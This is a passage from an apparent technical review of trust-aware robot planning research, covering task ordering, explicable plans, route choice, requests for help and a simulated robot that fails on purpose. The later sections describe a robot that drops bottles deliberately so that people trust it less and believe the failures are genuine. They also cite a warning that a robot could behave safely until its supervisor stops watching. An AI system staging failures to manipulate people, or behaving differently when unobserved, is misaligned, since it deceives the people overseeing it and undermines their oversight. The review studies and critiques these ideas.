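The drivers' behaviour gives more specific reasons to doubt the model. Yu and colleagues noticed that drivers' trust did not always rise when they saw the car handle the same incident several times, and that those whose trust had been low for a long time struggled to regain it. A model that stores only the current level of trust cannot represent how long it has been low, so it will overestimate how easily these drivers regain trust.

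## Doing the easy tasks first

A robot that leaves the wine glass until last seems to sacrifice efficiency for trust, but that description can mean three different things.

The robot gives up the least when it only postpones a reward. It does the same work in a different order, so it loses only the discount on later points. If nobody intervenes in the table task, starting with the glass is worth 7.89 points at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, compared with 7.79 for leaving it until last (own calculation).

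A robot can also give up reward now and recover it later, for example by performing a demonstration that scores nothing. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran a user study to test whether a robot that planned to win trust would increase the team's return.

Some robots give up task performance that they never recover, because their designers reward trust itself. A robot that gets λ points for each unit of trust will give up as many as λ task points to raise trust by one unit, even on its last move, when no later task can benefit. The robot in the table task gets no such points. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that rewarding trust alone harms task performance, and describes a remedy in which the bonus for trust shrinks over time. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* also rewards trust, but its strict constraint on task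 performance limits how much the car can give up for it.

### The table-clearing experiments

In the table-clearing experiments, the trust-POMDP robot only postponed a reward. Chen and colleagues, who published the results in 2018 and later added effect sizes, compared it with a robot whose policy was computed from the trust-free model. The trust-POMDP robot moved the three bottles first, then the can, then the glass. The other robot reached for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Each person worked with only one robot, so experience with one could not affect how they treated the other.

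Both robots always succeeded, so a team got the full 8 points only if the person never stepped in.

For the online experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 208 people through Mechanical Turk and removed seven for failed attention checks or missing data. The remaining participants, 101 with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the other one, watched videos and chose at each step whether to intervene. In the laboratory, 20 people, ten per policy, sat with a real robot arm and could press a button to stop it and then remove the object themselves. Chen and colleagues did not refit the model for the arm, so the laboratory robot followed a plan based on how people had reacted to videos.

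| | Online videos | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Difference in score | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size d | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Fall in interventions at the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fall in interventions at the glass | 31% | 71% |

F is the ratio of the variation between the groups to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. The effect size d is the gap between the average scores in standard deviations. In both experiments, teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher.

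The percentage falls are relative to the group with the trust-free policy. With ten people per group and one glass each, a fall of 71 per cent must mean seven interventions in the trust-free group and two in the other (own calculation). The five fewer interventions account for an average gain of 1.5 points per team. The difference for the glass alone is not quite significant (p = 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, own calculation), so the result with the arm also depends on the can.

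Chen and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the laboratory to inattentive online participants and to the difference between a video and a real robot. Both explanations are plausible, but 20 people are too few to estimate the effect's size precisely. It could be from about 0.5 to 2.5, which overlaps slightly with the online range of 0.1 to 0.7 (own calculation).

Chen and colleagues call the trust-free policy "myopic", which is a little misleading because it plans over the whole task. In its model, people are equally likely to stop the robot at the glass no matter when it gets there, so every order earns the same total before discounting. The robot starts with the glass only because of the discount, which favours that order by at most 0.1 points (own calculation). A designer who ignored trust but started with unbreakable objects when orders were nearly tied would have got the same order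 as the trust-POMDP.

### Fewer interventions without higher average trust

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how average trust developed, even though the trust-POMDP group intervened less. One might expect that group to have trusted their robot more if moving the bottles first builds trust.

They offer a partial explanation, which is that two effects cancelled out. People intervened more early on when the robot started with the glass, and trust doesn't grow when people intervene. But some people let it take the glass, and their trust rose a lot because early successes count for more. If so, among people whose robot started with the glass, trust should rise sharply after the first move for those who let it act and stay flat for the rest. Plotting these two subgroups separately would test this.

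However, that explanation isn't needed to account for the fall in interventions. Suppose average trust rises from 5 to 6 during the task in both groups. If one robot reaches for the glass when trust is 5 and the other when it is 6, people will intervene less often with the second, even though trust rises identically in both groups. The plan can work as long as trust has risen by the time the robot reaches for the glass, even if bottles are no better than other objects at raising it.

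The lack of a difference in trust is also weak evidence that the groups were equal. Even the online experiment had only an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations (own calculation), and the laboratory experiment could have missed a much larger gap.

Because early successes had a stronger effect on trust, Chen and colleagues computed a new plan. They used the data from the real arm to fit separate trust dynamics for the first two steps and the last three. Under this plan, the robot moves the can second instead of fourth. They did not test the plan on people. If both robots kept to their usual orders, the early attempts at the can all came from the robot that had just gone for the glass, while the late attempts all came from the robot that had already moved three bottles. The larger rise in trust after an early success with the can could therefore be due to the glass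 or to differences between the groups. But the new plan applies the estimate to people who have seen only one bottle moved.

### What a fixed order would have achieved

In the experiments, people's behaviour depended on what they had already seen the robot do, which contradicts the trust-free model. This supports the trust dynamics and the advice to start with safe objects, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate a hidden state. An ordinary MDP could have produced the same task order by counting the successes so far and treating interventions as less likely as the count grew.

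The experiments had no group in which the robot followed a fixed order of bottles, can and glass without estimating anything. Chen and colleagues consider it a main advantage of their robot that it can decide whether to build trust with a bottle or go straight for the glass when trust is already high. But they describe only one order in these experiments and do not report how often the robot departed from it. The robot had also learned very little about the person before it reached for the can, because people's reactions to a bottle are such weak evidence of their trust. Chen and colleagues write that the robot estimated trust "solely from the trust dynamics model", which may just mean that it didn't see the questionnaire answers. Read literally, the phrase means that the robot predicted trust from what had happened and did not treat an intervention as evidence that trust was already low.

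Knowing a person's trust would also have helped the robot very little in this task, because a fixed easy-first order is close to the best plan for almost everybody. With someone who would never stop the robot, going straight for the glass earns at most 0.1 points more after discounting, and nothing more without discounting (own calculation). With anyone less trusting, the robot scores higher by leaving the glass until later.

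Chen and colleagues already had some of the data for this comparison. Of the people whose choices they used to fit the model in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, about 38 saw an order picked in advance (own calculation), and some of these orders put the glass last. The people who saw those orders could be compared with the 101 people in the trust-POMDP group, because both groups used the same website and worked with a robot that never failed. There would be too few people to settle the matter. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, half the online effect, a new experiment would need about 390 people per group (own calculation).

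It would also need a task in which waiting can lower the score, such as one where the team might have to stop before the table is clear. With the intervention rates from the real arm, the glass earns 0.9 points on average if it comes first and 2.4 if the robot gets to it last. Counting only the glass, waiting is better if the chance of getting that far is above 37.5 per cent (own calculation). If the person is known to be trusting, the robot should wait much less readily, so an estimate of trust could be useful here.

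The experiments also can't distinguish a robot that uses trust to score points from one that simply maximises trust. According to *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the two would behave much the same in this task, and a difference would be hard to detect in samples of this size. In 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-POMDP scored significantly higher than the trust-maximising robot (F(1,9998) = 26.03, p < 0.001). But if the runs were split evenly, the gap was only about a tenth of a standard deviation (own calculation), and the simulation assumed that the model of people was correct.

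### Comparisons with fixed rules in other tasks

Later researchers have tested related robots against fixed rules, though in tasks where the robot could not choose the order. Mangalindan and colleagues tested two versions of the shelf-collecting robot. One never asked for help. The other, a trust-aware version, asked for help with a hard object unless it estimated the probability of high trust to be above 0.73. Eighteen participants with usable data worked with both versions in random order, on 20 easy and 20 hard objects each time. The median score was 69 with the robot that never asked and 84 with the trust-aware one (p = 0.0007). People's average score on a trust survey was 44 beforehand, 44.9 after the robot that never asked and 50.7 after the trust-aware one.

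This is better evidence for tracking trust than the table experiments provide, because the robot's choices depended on its trust estimate. It is not evidence for planning ahead, because a one-step policy with the same estimate would have behaved the same way. If the person lets the robot try a hard object, the attempt earns 1.25 points on average, while asking for help earns 1. On immediate reward alone, the robot should therefore try whenever the person is more than 80 per cent likely to let it. The estimated probability that the person lets it try is 0.94 at high trust and 0.43 at low trust, so the robot should try when the probability of high trust is above 0.73 (own calculation), which is the threshold the full planner found. Immediate reward is enough to explain when the robot asked for help, even if asking also raised trust.

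The fixed rule was also a weak baseline. Mangalindan and colleagues chose it because they expected an attempt at a hard object to earn 1.02 points, against 1 for asking for help. Always asking for help with hard objects would have given an expected score of 75.8 over the 40 objects, compared with 76.2 for never asking (own calculation), and would have avoided every failure and interruption on the hard ones. The experiment didn't test a robot that always asked, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from estimating trust and how much from asking for help at all. Some of the gain may have been luck, since the fitted model predicts an average of at most 79 points even with a person whose trust is always high (own calculation).

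In Mangalindan and Srivastava's moving-ball study, the robot that planned several steps ahead did better than a baseline policy for most participants. The planner used estimates of both trust and engagement, so the result doesn't isolate the value of either.

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger rule. People steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares, and both the person and the robot had partly wrong information about the ice. The robot could follow a command, block it or take over. Under the hand-written rule, the robot stepped in when a command led to danger or a longer path, and gave way if the person insisted. The adaptive robot estimated how likely the person was to comply and searched ahead for the best response. Among the 25 participants with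 usable data, the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than the rule-based one (p < 0.001), and 68 per cent liked working with it best.

The adaptive robot differed from the rule in both its estimate of the person and its longer look-ahead, and the experiment with people did not test their effects separately. Natarajan and colleagues separated them only in simulation, where a planner that looked ahead without a model of the person did worse than the full version. The simulated people differed in expertise and in willingness to comply. The full version was built to estimate willingness to comply, so it had an advantage that it might not have with real people.

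None of these studies tested a fixed easy-first order, and Mangalindan and colleagues leave the scheduling of easy and hard objects to future work. Whether the order would help elsewhere depends partly on whether wary people will let the robot do the easy tasks. In the shelf task, they nearly always let it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, people with low trust sent the robot on only about half of the easy deliveries. Based on that study's estimates, three easy deliveries would restore trust through successes in about 22 per cent of these people, compared with 40 per cent if they always let the robot try (own calculation).

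## Accepting a costlier action for the sake of trust

A robot that moves the bottles before the glass does the same work in a different order. Researchers have also studied robots that choose an action that looks worse in itself, such as walking the long way round, driving a longer route or handing a job back to the person. Such an action is a trust-building move if the robot chooses it at least partly because it raises trust, even though another action would give a higher immediate reward. A detour does not qualify if it gives the highest immediate reward by keeping a nervous supervisor from stopping the robot, because the robot would then take it even if trust could never change.

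### Plans that people expect

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that runs errands in an office, such as taking coffee from one room to another, while a person decides whether to watch it. The robot has a correct map of the office, but the person does not. The person may expect the robot to use a corridor that is full of rubble, or think the route it takes does not exist. The robot's most efficient plan can therefore look like a malfunction.

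An explicable plan matches what the person expects the robot to do, even if it costs more. Zahedi and colleagues give each plan π a score:

EX(π) = −δ(πᴱ, π)

Here πᴱ is the plan the person expects and δ is the distance between the two plans, often the difference in cost as the person would calculate it. A score of zero means the robot does what the person expects. The robot can reach zero by following the expected plan, or by explaining why another plan is better ("there is rubble in that corridor") so that the person expects that plan instead.

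This model has four levels of trust. The robot asks the person for the current level, so trust is not hidden and an MDP is enough. The MDP's state is the trust level, and in each round the robot chooses between the explicable plan and the lowest-cost plan. The general model also allows a compromise between the two, but the experiments did not include it.

The trust dynamics depend on whether the person is watching. Let ω(i) be the probability that someone at trust level i watches the robot. After an explicable plan, trust always rises by one level. After any other plan, there are three possibilities:

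- trust rises by one level with probability 1 − ω(i), because the person wasn't watching and only hears that the robot succeeded;
- trust stays the same with probability ω(i) × P(EX), where P(EX) is the chance that a person who sees a plan with that score forgives it;
- trust falls by one level with probability ω(i) × (1 − P(EX)).

In the experiments, P(EX) was zero for the lowest-cost plan, so anyone who saw it lost a level of trust, unless their trust was already at the minimum. If nobody watches, that plan and the explicable plan have the same effect on trust. The explicable plan is therefore most useful with people who have little trust, because they watch a lot.

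Under the computed policy, the robot took the explicable plan at the two lower levels of trust and the lowest-cost plan at the two higher ones. Zahedi and colleagues varied the monitoring rates, the discount factor and the order of the tasks, and most settings gave the same policy. They also tried the method on a simulated Mars rover whose supervisor doesn't know that the rover can carry several samples at once. The rover took the explicable plan at every level of trust except the highest. Starting from the lowest level, its expected cost was 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always took the explicable plan.

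In the office, each level of trust came with its own task, much as a manager might give harder jobs to a trusted employee. The table shows the cost of each plan, together with monitoring rates that Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their participants:

| Trust level | Chance that the person watches | Explicable plan | Cheapest plan | Break-even cost of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.72 | 8 | 6 | 8.8 |
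| 2 | 0.64 | 12 | 6 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 17 | 8 | 25.2 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.23 | 500 | 19 | 2,083 |

The last column was calculated for this report. Under the model's assumptions, a person who sees the lowest-cost plan will stop the robot, which wastes the steps already taken and adds a penalty for not finishing. If a stop costs more than the break-even figure, the explicable plan has a lower average cost in that round, before counting any effect on trust.

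A one-step policy would therefore make the same choices as the planner if a stop cost between 15.4 and 25.2 units. It would take the explicable plan at the two lower trust levels because people at those levels are likely to stop any other plan. Gaining trust also doesn't lower the robot's costs in this office. The explicable plan costs 8 at the lowest level, whereas even the lowest-cost plan costs 19 at the highest, and the model doesn't reward the robot for doing a harder job. The robot may therefore be choosing the explicable plan only to avoid being stopped, not to build trust.

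### Seventy-nine supervisors

Zahedi and colleagues tested the policy on 79 people, nearly all of them students. In each of ten rounds, the person supervising the robot chose whether to watch it or label images. A finished errand earned 100 points and a failed one lost 200. Labelling earned another 100, and stopping a robot that was going wrong earned 50. With this scoring, it makes sense to watch only if the robot seems to have less than a 60 per cent chance of success (own calculation).

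One group worked with the trust-aware robot. In the other three groups, the robot always took the explicable plan, always took the lowest-cost plan, or chose between the two at random. After every round, people answered Muir's four questions, and their average answer determined the next task.

The total cost, which was the cost of the robot's plans plus the minutes people spent watching, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the always-explicable robot. Nearly all of this difference comes from the fourth task. If each robot does every task once, the costs add up to 8 + 12 + 8 + 19 = 47 for the trust-aware robot and 8 + 12 + 17 + 500 = 537 for the explicable one. The fourth task accounts for 481 of the 490-unit difference, or 98 per cent (own calculation).

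The explicable robot's total cost was high partly because it was so good at winning trust. If trust rises by a level each round, the robot reaches the fourth task in round four and repeats it until round ten, for a total cost of 3,537. The trust-aware robot's total over the same rounds would be 161. Both figures are close to the averages in the experiment. If the explicable plan for the fourth task had cost 38, twice as much as the least costly plan, the totals would have been 303 and 161 (own calculation). The trust-aware robot would still have saved about half, instead of 95 per cent. The size of the effect mostly reflects the cost that the researchers assigned to getting through rubble.

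The statistics for this comparison contain an error. Zahedi and colleagues report t = 9.63, where t is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. They give standard deviations of 4,045 for the explicable robot and 41 for the trust-aware one, and their other tests imply that these groups had 10 and 18 people after exclusions. Those numbers give a t of about 3.2, or 2.4 in a version of the test that allows for unequal spreads (own calculation). The same calculation roughly reproduces the reported t values for trust, so the group sizes are probably right.

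The standard deviation of 4,045 is probably the misprint. The total cost of ten rounds can't exceed 5,030 units, including three minutes of watching per round. With an average of 3,170, the standard deviation can't exceed about 2,600, and a value near 1,350 would give the reported t (own calculation). The trust-aware robot's total cost is significantly lower in any case.

That total leaves out the cost of an unfinished errand, which the planner's own model includes. By this measure, a robot that always took the lowest-cost plan might have done best. Its plans cost 6, 6, 8 and 19 units, never more than the trust-aware robot's, and would have cost even less when people stopped the robot before it finished. Zahedi and colleagues compared the trust-aware robot's costs with those of the explicable and random robots, and used the lowest-cost robot to compare trust.

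The results on trust are clearer. In the last round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the lowest-cost plan. Both differences were significant. Trust seemed to grow faster with the always-explicable robot than with the trust-aware one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.149). Zahedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the two robots win trust about equally well. With groups of 10 and 18 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

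They also excluded everyone who had watched the robot in three or fewer rounds, because they had seen little of its behaviour. This seems to have removed 27 of the 79 participants (own calculation). But people who trust a robot watch it less, so the rule removed many of the people for whom a trust-building robot had worked best.

None of the robots in this experiment seems to have explained its actions. In the fourth task, a short message about the rubble might have saved the 481 units without any loss of trust. Zahedi and colleagues ask whether people care if a plan matched their expectations from the start or only after an explanation. How often a robot needs to take a detour would depend on the answer.

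They name a POMDP with trust as a hidden variable as the natural next step. A working robot can't ask the person four questions after every errand, but it might notice whether the person is watching. If all four levels of trust are equally likely at first, the probability of the highest level falls from 0.25 to 0.11 when the person watches and rises to 0.41 when they don't (own calculation). The tasks would also have to change, because if each level of trust has its own task, the robot can tell the level from the task it is given.

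The model assumes that the robot's map is right, so people can stop watching altogether without harm. For designers who doubt this, Zahedi and colleagues suggest adding a large penalty for failures that nobody sees, which would keep the robot from seeking complete trust. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) calculates how often a supervisor must watch a robot to keep it to safe plans at the lowest cost. It also warns that over repeated rounds a robot could behave safely but inefficiently until the supervisor stops watching, then break their trust when the stakes are high.

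### Longer routes

A self-driving car can choose a longer route so that its driver sees it deal with easier situations. Sheng and colleagues used their trust-POMDP to plan such routes and tested them in the driving simulator. Their map has eleven locations, A to K, and a stretch of road may contain a pedestrian, an obstacle, an oncoming truck or nothing. The car earns 5 points for an empty stretch, 3 for handling a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle, 1 for a truck and none when the driver takes over.

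The trust-POMDP chose the route A-D-G-J-K, which passes the truck, an empty stretch, the obstacle and then the pedestrian. The trust-free model chose A-C-E-H-K, which passes the pedestrian, an empty stretch, the obstacle and then the truck. Eleven people drove each route. Those on the trust-based route took over less and scored significantly more points (F(1,20) = 9.14, p < 0.01). The difference in points is about 1.3 standard deviations, but with so few people it could be from 0.4 to 2.2 (own calculation).

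Both routes contain the same four stretches in a different order, so this is another test of doing the easy tasks first. The trust-free baseline is even weaker here than in the table experiments. Sheng and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, and the trust-free model bases the chance of a takeover only on the incident, so it gives both routes exactly the same value. Nothing in the model favored putting the pedestrian first, and a different way of breaking ties could have produced the trust-based route.

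Drivers' trust departed from the pattern the plan relies on. On the trust-based route, average trust rose after the truck and on the empty road, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, even though the car can handle both safely. On the other route, trust dropped sharply at the pedestrian and recovered slowly. The easy start on the trust-based route may have helped by building trust before the difficult part, but trust was falling when these drivers reached their destination.

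Sheng and colleagues then treated trust at the destination as a goal in its own right, because it may affect whether the driver uses such cars again, a benefit that falls outside the modeled trip. This gives the car two goals, a short route and high final trust, and usually no single route is best for both.

Suppose there are three routes of 40, 50 and 60 miles, and they leave the driver's trust at 4, 5.5 and 5 on the seven-point scale. The 60-mile route is a worse choice than the 50-mile one, which is shorter and leaves trust higher. The other two are reasonable. Economists and engineers call such options Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is better on one goal without being worse on the other. These options form the Pareto curve on a graph of distance against trust.

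To find the curve, Sheng and colleagues combined the two goals into a single reward:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

R₁ rewards a short distance and R₂ rewards trust at the destination. The researchers raised the weight w₁ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and solved the POMDP each time. They used a different solver because their version of SARSOP doesn't handle several objectives. The best route is A-C-E-I-K when only distance counts, the longer A-D-F-H-K when only trust counts, and A-B-E-I-K when the two have equal weight.

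The weights set an exchange rate between miles and trust. The map measures distance in units of ten miles, so with equal weights the car will drive up to ten extra miles to raise final trust by one level (own calculation). A driver might not agree to that. Showing the whole curve lets the driver compare actual routes instead of choosing abstract weights. Yu and colleagues also avoid the exchange rate, by requiring trust to be high enough at the end.

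The route with the highest final trust begins and ends with an oncoming truck, the easiest of the three incidents. The route that scored best on points ends with the pedestrian instead. If a trip's last impression affects the next one, easy tasks may be useful at the end as well as at the start. However, nobody has tested the routes on this curve with drivers. The routes depend on trust dynamics that Sheng and colleagues fitted to people watching videos, and in the simulator, trust fell during incidents that the car can handle safely.

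### Asking for help

Mangalindan and colleagues studied a robot that collects objects from shelves. When it asks for help, it gives up its attempt and the person picks up the object by remote control. A successful attempt earns 3 points, a request for help earns 1, an intervention earns nothing and a failed attempt loses 4. The robot succeeds with 97 per cent of the easy objects and 75 per cent of the hard ones.

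The robot asks for help only with hard objects, and only if the probability of high trust is 0.73 or lower. This probability starts at 0.82, so the robot tries the first hard object. If it fails or the person stops it, the published update lowers the probability to 0.57, and the robot asks for help with the next four hard objects before it tries again. After a long run of successes, a setback leads to only two requests (own calculation). A simple rule such as "after a setback with a hard object, ask for help with the next three" could produce much the same behaviour.

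The robot's starting belief about human trust matters a good deal. In the hospital study, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, 94 per cent of people started with low trust, perhaps because they had seen failures during practice. A shelf robot that started with that belief would ask for help with nine hard objects before trying one itself (own calculation).

In the experiment, the robot with this policy scored significantly higher than one that never asked. Mangalindan and colleagues compared the scores using a statistical test for separate groups, although every participant worked with both robots. A paired test would normally be more sensitive, so this choice probably didn't exaggerate the result.

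The paper describes the robot as building trust and avoiding interruptions when it asks for help. But immediate reward alone gives the same threshold of 0.73, so the robot asks only when immediate reward already justifies asking. Its requests therefore do not meet the definition of a trust-building move.

Asking may not even be the better way to restore trust. A person with low trust lets the robot try a hard object 43 per cent of the time, and a success then restores trust with probability 0.64. Adding the small chances of recovery after a failure or an intervention gives the first row of this table (own calculation):

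| Robot's action with a hard object | Low trust becomes high | High trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to pick it up | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Asks for help | 0.13 | 1.00 |

On these figures, asking protects existing trust, and trying is better at winning back lost trust. Trying raises average trust more whenever the probability of high trust is below 0.62 (own calculation). A robot that optimized only for trust would therefore take more risks with the people who trust it least, whereas the actual policy is to ask them for help. The estimates are too rough to settle this, because the gap between 0.29 and 0.13 is only about half its standard error if the errors are independent (own calculation).

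People reported significantly more trust after working with the robot that asked for help than with the one that never asked (p = 0.034), although the rise from before the experiment was not quite significant (p = 0.055). But a robot that never asks would fail with about four of the 20 hard objects, and people would stop it at about four more (own calculation, from the rates in the first experiment). The robot that asked avoided many of these failures and interventions, so people may have trusted it more because they saw it fail less, regardless of what they thought of the requests.

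Having the robot plan for an object it knows is the last one would help distinguish the two explanations. Trust has no further use then, so the robot should ask only if asking brings a higher immediate reward. If it asks more readily earlier in the task, the extra asking serves to build trust. With the shelf estimates, there would be little of it, so a task in which trust had more effect on later rewards would be a better test.

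### Asking a busy supervisor

In the moving-ball study by Mangalindan and Srivastava, the robot's requests for help depended on the person's engagement with the ball as well as on trust. The robot never asked for help with easy objects. When engagement was below 5 out of 10, it always asked for help with hard ones. Above that, it asked only when trust was low, and the more engaged the person was, the less trust the robot needed to try without asking.

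This policy sounds more sophisticated than the first one, but immediate reward explains nearly all of it too. As before, trying a hard object pays better than asking if the person is more than 80 per cent likely to allow it. Leaving aside the points for following the ball, the fitted behaviour model puts this boundary at

0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement = 4.09

At an engagement of 8.5, the robot should try if trust is above 3.4, and at 7, trust must be above 6.4. Below an engagement of 5.2, even a trust of 10 is not enough (own calculation). The planner switches to asking every time at almost exactly this level of engagement.

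In this study, asking for help seems to be good for trust. A request for help with a hard object adds 0.52 to the next level of trust, before the general decay that applies after every event. An attempt adds an average of 0.36 if the person is 80 per cent likely to allow it (own calculation). This fits what Mangalindan and colleagues believe about requests but conflicts with the two-level estimates for people with low trust. The gain is too small to affect the plan, because an extra 0.16 points of trust would add about 0.04 points of reward over all the later objects (own calculation), while a single request earns 1.

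Mangalindan and Srivastava also expected requests to help by letting people finish with the ball before they turn to the robot, but their estimates show only a slight effect. Asking raises engagement by about 0.2 points in three of the four conditions and lowers it by the same amount in the fourth.

They report that the robot asks for help when trust is below a threshold, and that at normal ball speed this threshold is lower after a failure or an intervention. Their explanation is that the robot asks in order to avoid another interruption. But a lower threshold means fewer requests, so either the reported direction of the change or the explanation must be wrong.

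Only five people tested the policy. Each worked with this robot and with one that always tried to pick up the object, for 30 objects per robot. The median score was 65.75 with the robot that asked for help and 57 with the other, and people interrupted them 16 and 23 times in total, respectively. The lower number of interruptions does not show that people trusted the first robot more, because it made fewer attempts that they could interrupt. It scored higher with most participants, which means at most four of the five. Chance alone would produce a result of four or more out of five 19 per cent of the time (own calculation).

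More recently, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) got good results from requests for help without modelling trust. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, they trained a four-legged robot to alert its supervisor when it was likely to get stuck and the person was likely to be able to help. They also describe the problem as a POMDP, but the hidden factors are the usefulness of help and the supervisor's skill. In place of an explicit belief, a neural network trained on simulated missions summarizes the robot's recent history.

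Twenty people then supervised the real robot as it explored an area outdoors, while they also checked objects that it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute missions:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

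The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved or had explored nothing new for several seconds. With the learned alerts, the robot explored significantly more than with this rule (14 per cent, own calculation), and people reported significantly less workload. Trust did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.331), though with 20 people a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule scored slightly higher on trust because its alerts came when people could see that the robot had stopped.

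Jiang and colleagues also measured the value of help, which the shelf studies had set at 1 point. They replayed 40 situations from the simulator, each with and without a person's help, and the robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help. A trust-POMDP for deciding when to ask for help could use such a measurement in its reward, and would then be less likely to ask someone with little trust in the robot when that person's help wouldn't make much difference.

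## Failing on purpose to lower trust

A robot that usually breaks the wine glass loses points when people trust it too much, because the team does better if the person stops it. Chen and colleagues simulated such a robot using their model of people, which they had fitted to the table-clearing task. The robot sometimes planned to drop plastic bottles on purpose, so that the person would trust it less and stop it when it reached for the glass.

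### A robot that breaks nine glasses in ten

In these simulations, the arm has a 0.9 probability of failing when it handles the glass. Chen and colleagues first computed a plan for a robot that could not fail deliberately. This robot reverses the easy-first order and reaches for the glass first, because the person's trust is lowest at the start and they are most likely to step in then.

They then let the robot fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The new plan starts with the can. If the person intervenes, the robot infers that trust is already low and reaches for the glass next. If the person lets it take the can, it infers that trust is high, drops all three bottles and only then reaches for the glass.

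Chen and colleagues describe the robot's attempt at the can as a way of seeking information. But the can is also worth 2 points, and a person who had just watched three bottles fall would be more inclined to stop the robot from taking it, so the robot might take the can first even if it learned nothing by doing so. The information does matter for deciding whether to drop the bottles next, since dropping them in front of somebody who already distrusts the robot wastes points.

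### When dropping bottles pays

As calculated earlier, this robot loses 7.8 points on average if nobody stops it at the glass, and scores zero if someone does. Dropping three bottles scores 0.9 points less than reaching for the glass straight after the can and moving the bottles properly afterwards. Dropping them is therefore worthwhile if it makes an intervention at the glass at least about 12 percentage points more likely. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points (own calculation). Chen and colleagues do not say why they lowered the reward, but the robot probably did not drop bottles under the original reward.

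The estimates from the shelf-collecting study suggest that people's behaviour can change this much. There, high trust survived a failure with an easy object only 29 per cent of the time, and people stopped the robot at 6 per cent of hard objects at high trust and 57 per cent at low trust. Combined with the scoring for the glass, these figures give the following results for a person who starts with high trust (own calculation):

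| Bottles dropped | Chance of an intervention at the glass | Points saved by the last drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | – |
| 1 | 42% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.2 |

On these figures, the first drop is worthwhile even if a bottle counts for a full point, the second is worthwhile only at the reduced reward, and the third isn't worthwhile at either. The 29 per cent figure is very uncertain, though, and people would probably guard a wine glass more closely than groceries.

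### What the simulation compared

Chen and colleagues ran this policy 10,000 times and compared it with a policy that maximises trust. This policy scored −1.36 on average and the trust-maximising policy scored −1.65, a significant difference (F(1,19998) = 18.04, p < 0.001).

The trust-maximising robot also starts with the glass, for two reasons. The person is most likely to step in at the start, and then they won't see the robot fail. If they do see it fail, the model predicts a smaller loss of trust because there is less trust to lose. The second reason is doubtful, because Desai and colleagues found that early failures damaged trust more than late ones.

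Maximising trust can therefore lower the team's reward. This follows from the scoring alone, because when the robot's chance of success with the glass is below 75 per cent, making people more willing to let it try lowers the team's average score. The effect in the simulation is small. The gap of 0.29 points is 0.06 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 4,350 people per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (own calculation).

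The robot was tested only with simulated people, whose behavior came from the fitted model. That model has no variable for intent, so the simulated people react the same way to a staged failure as to a real one.

The comparison also does not show how much deliberate failure adds, because the two policies have different goals. Chen and colleagues did not score the best plan without deliberate failures under the same rewards, but their figures give a rough upper limit. The trust-maximising robot presumably never fails on purpose, since failures lower trust, so a robot that cannot fail on purpose could follow the same policy and score −1.65. The best plan without deliberate failures must score at least that much, so deliberate failures add at most about 0.29 points (own calculation).

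Even with deliberate failures, the robot often breaks the glass. The team loses points only when the robot drops the can or breaks the glass. If the robot never drops the can, an average of −1.36 means that people let it try the glass in at least 17 per cent of runs, and that the glass breaks in at least 16 per cent. A robot that could leave the glass to the person, for the same zero points as an intervention, would never score below zero. This option would raise the average by at least 1.36 points, more than four times the most that deliberate failure can add (own calculation).

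### The argument for deliberate failure

The case for dropping the bottles rests on four premises:

1. The robot has an accurate estimate of how often it fails with the glass.
2. People who see it drop bottles become more likely to stop it at the glass.
3. It has no cheaper way to make them step in.
4. They believe that the failures are genuine.

If all four hold and the bottles are worth little enough, failing on purpose raises the team's score.

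Failing on purpose can lower the team's score if the estimated failure rate is wrong. Suppose that dropping the bottles makes an intervention 30 percentage points more likely. If the robot breaks nine glasses in ten, the team gains 1.44 points. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the team loses 1.44 points, because it has given up the bottles to prevent attempts that were worth making (own calculation). A manufacturer could find out which rate is right by testing the gripper on a few dozen glasses, so this objection is serious mainly for a robot that meets unfamiliar glassware or whose gripper wears out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the robot's capabilities as fixed.

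### Whether a dropped bottle lowers trust

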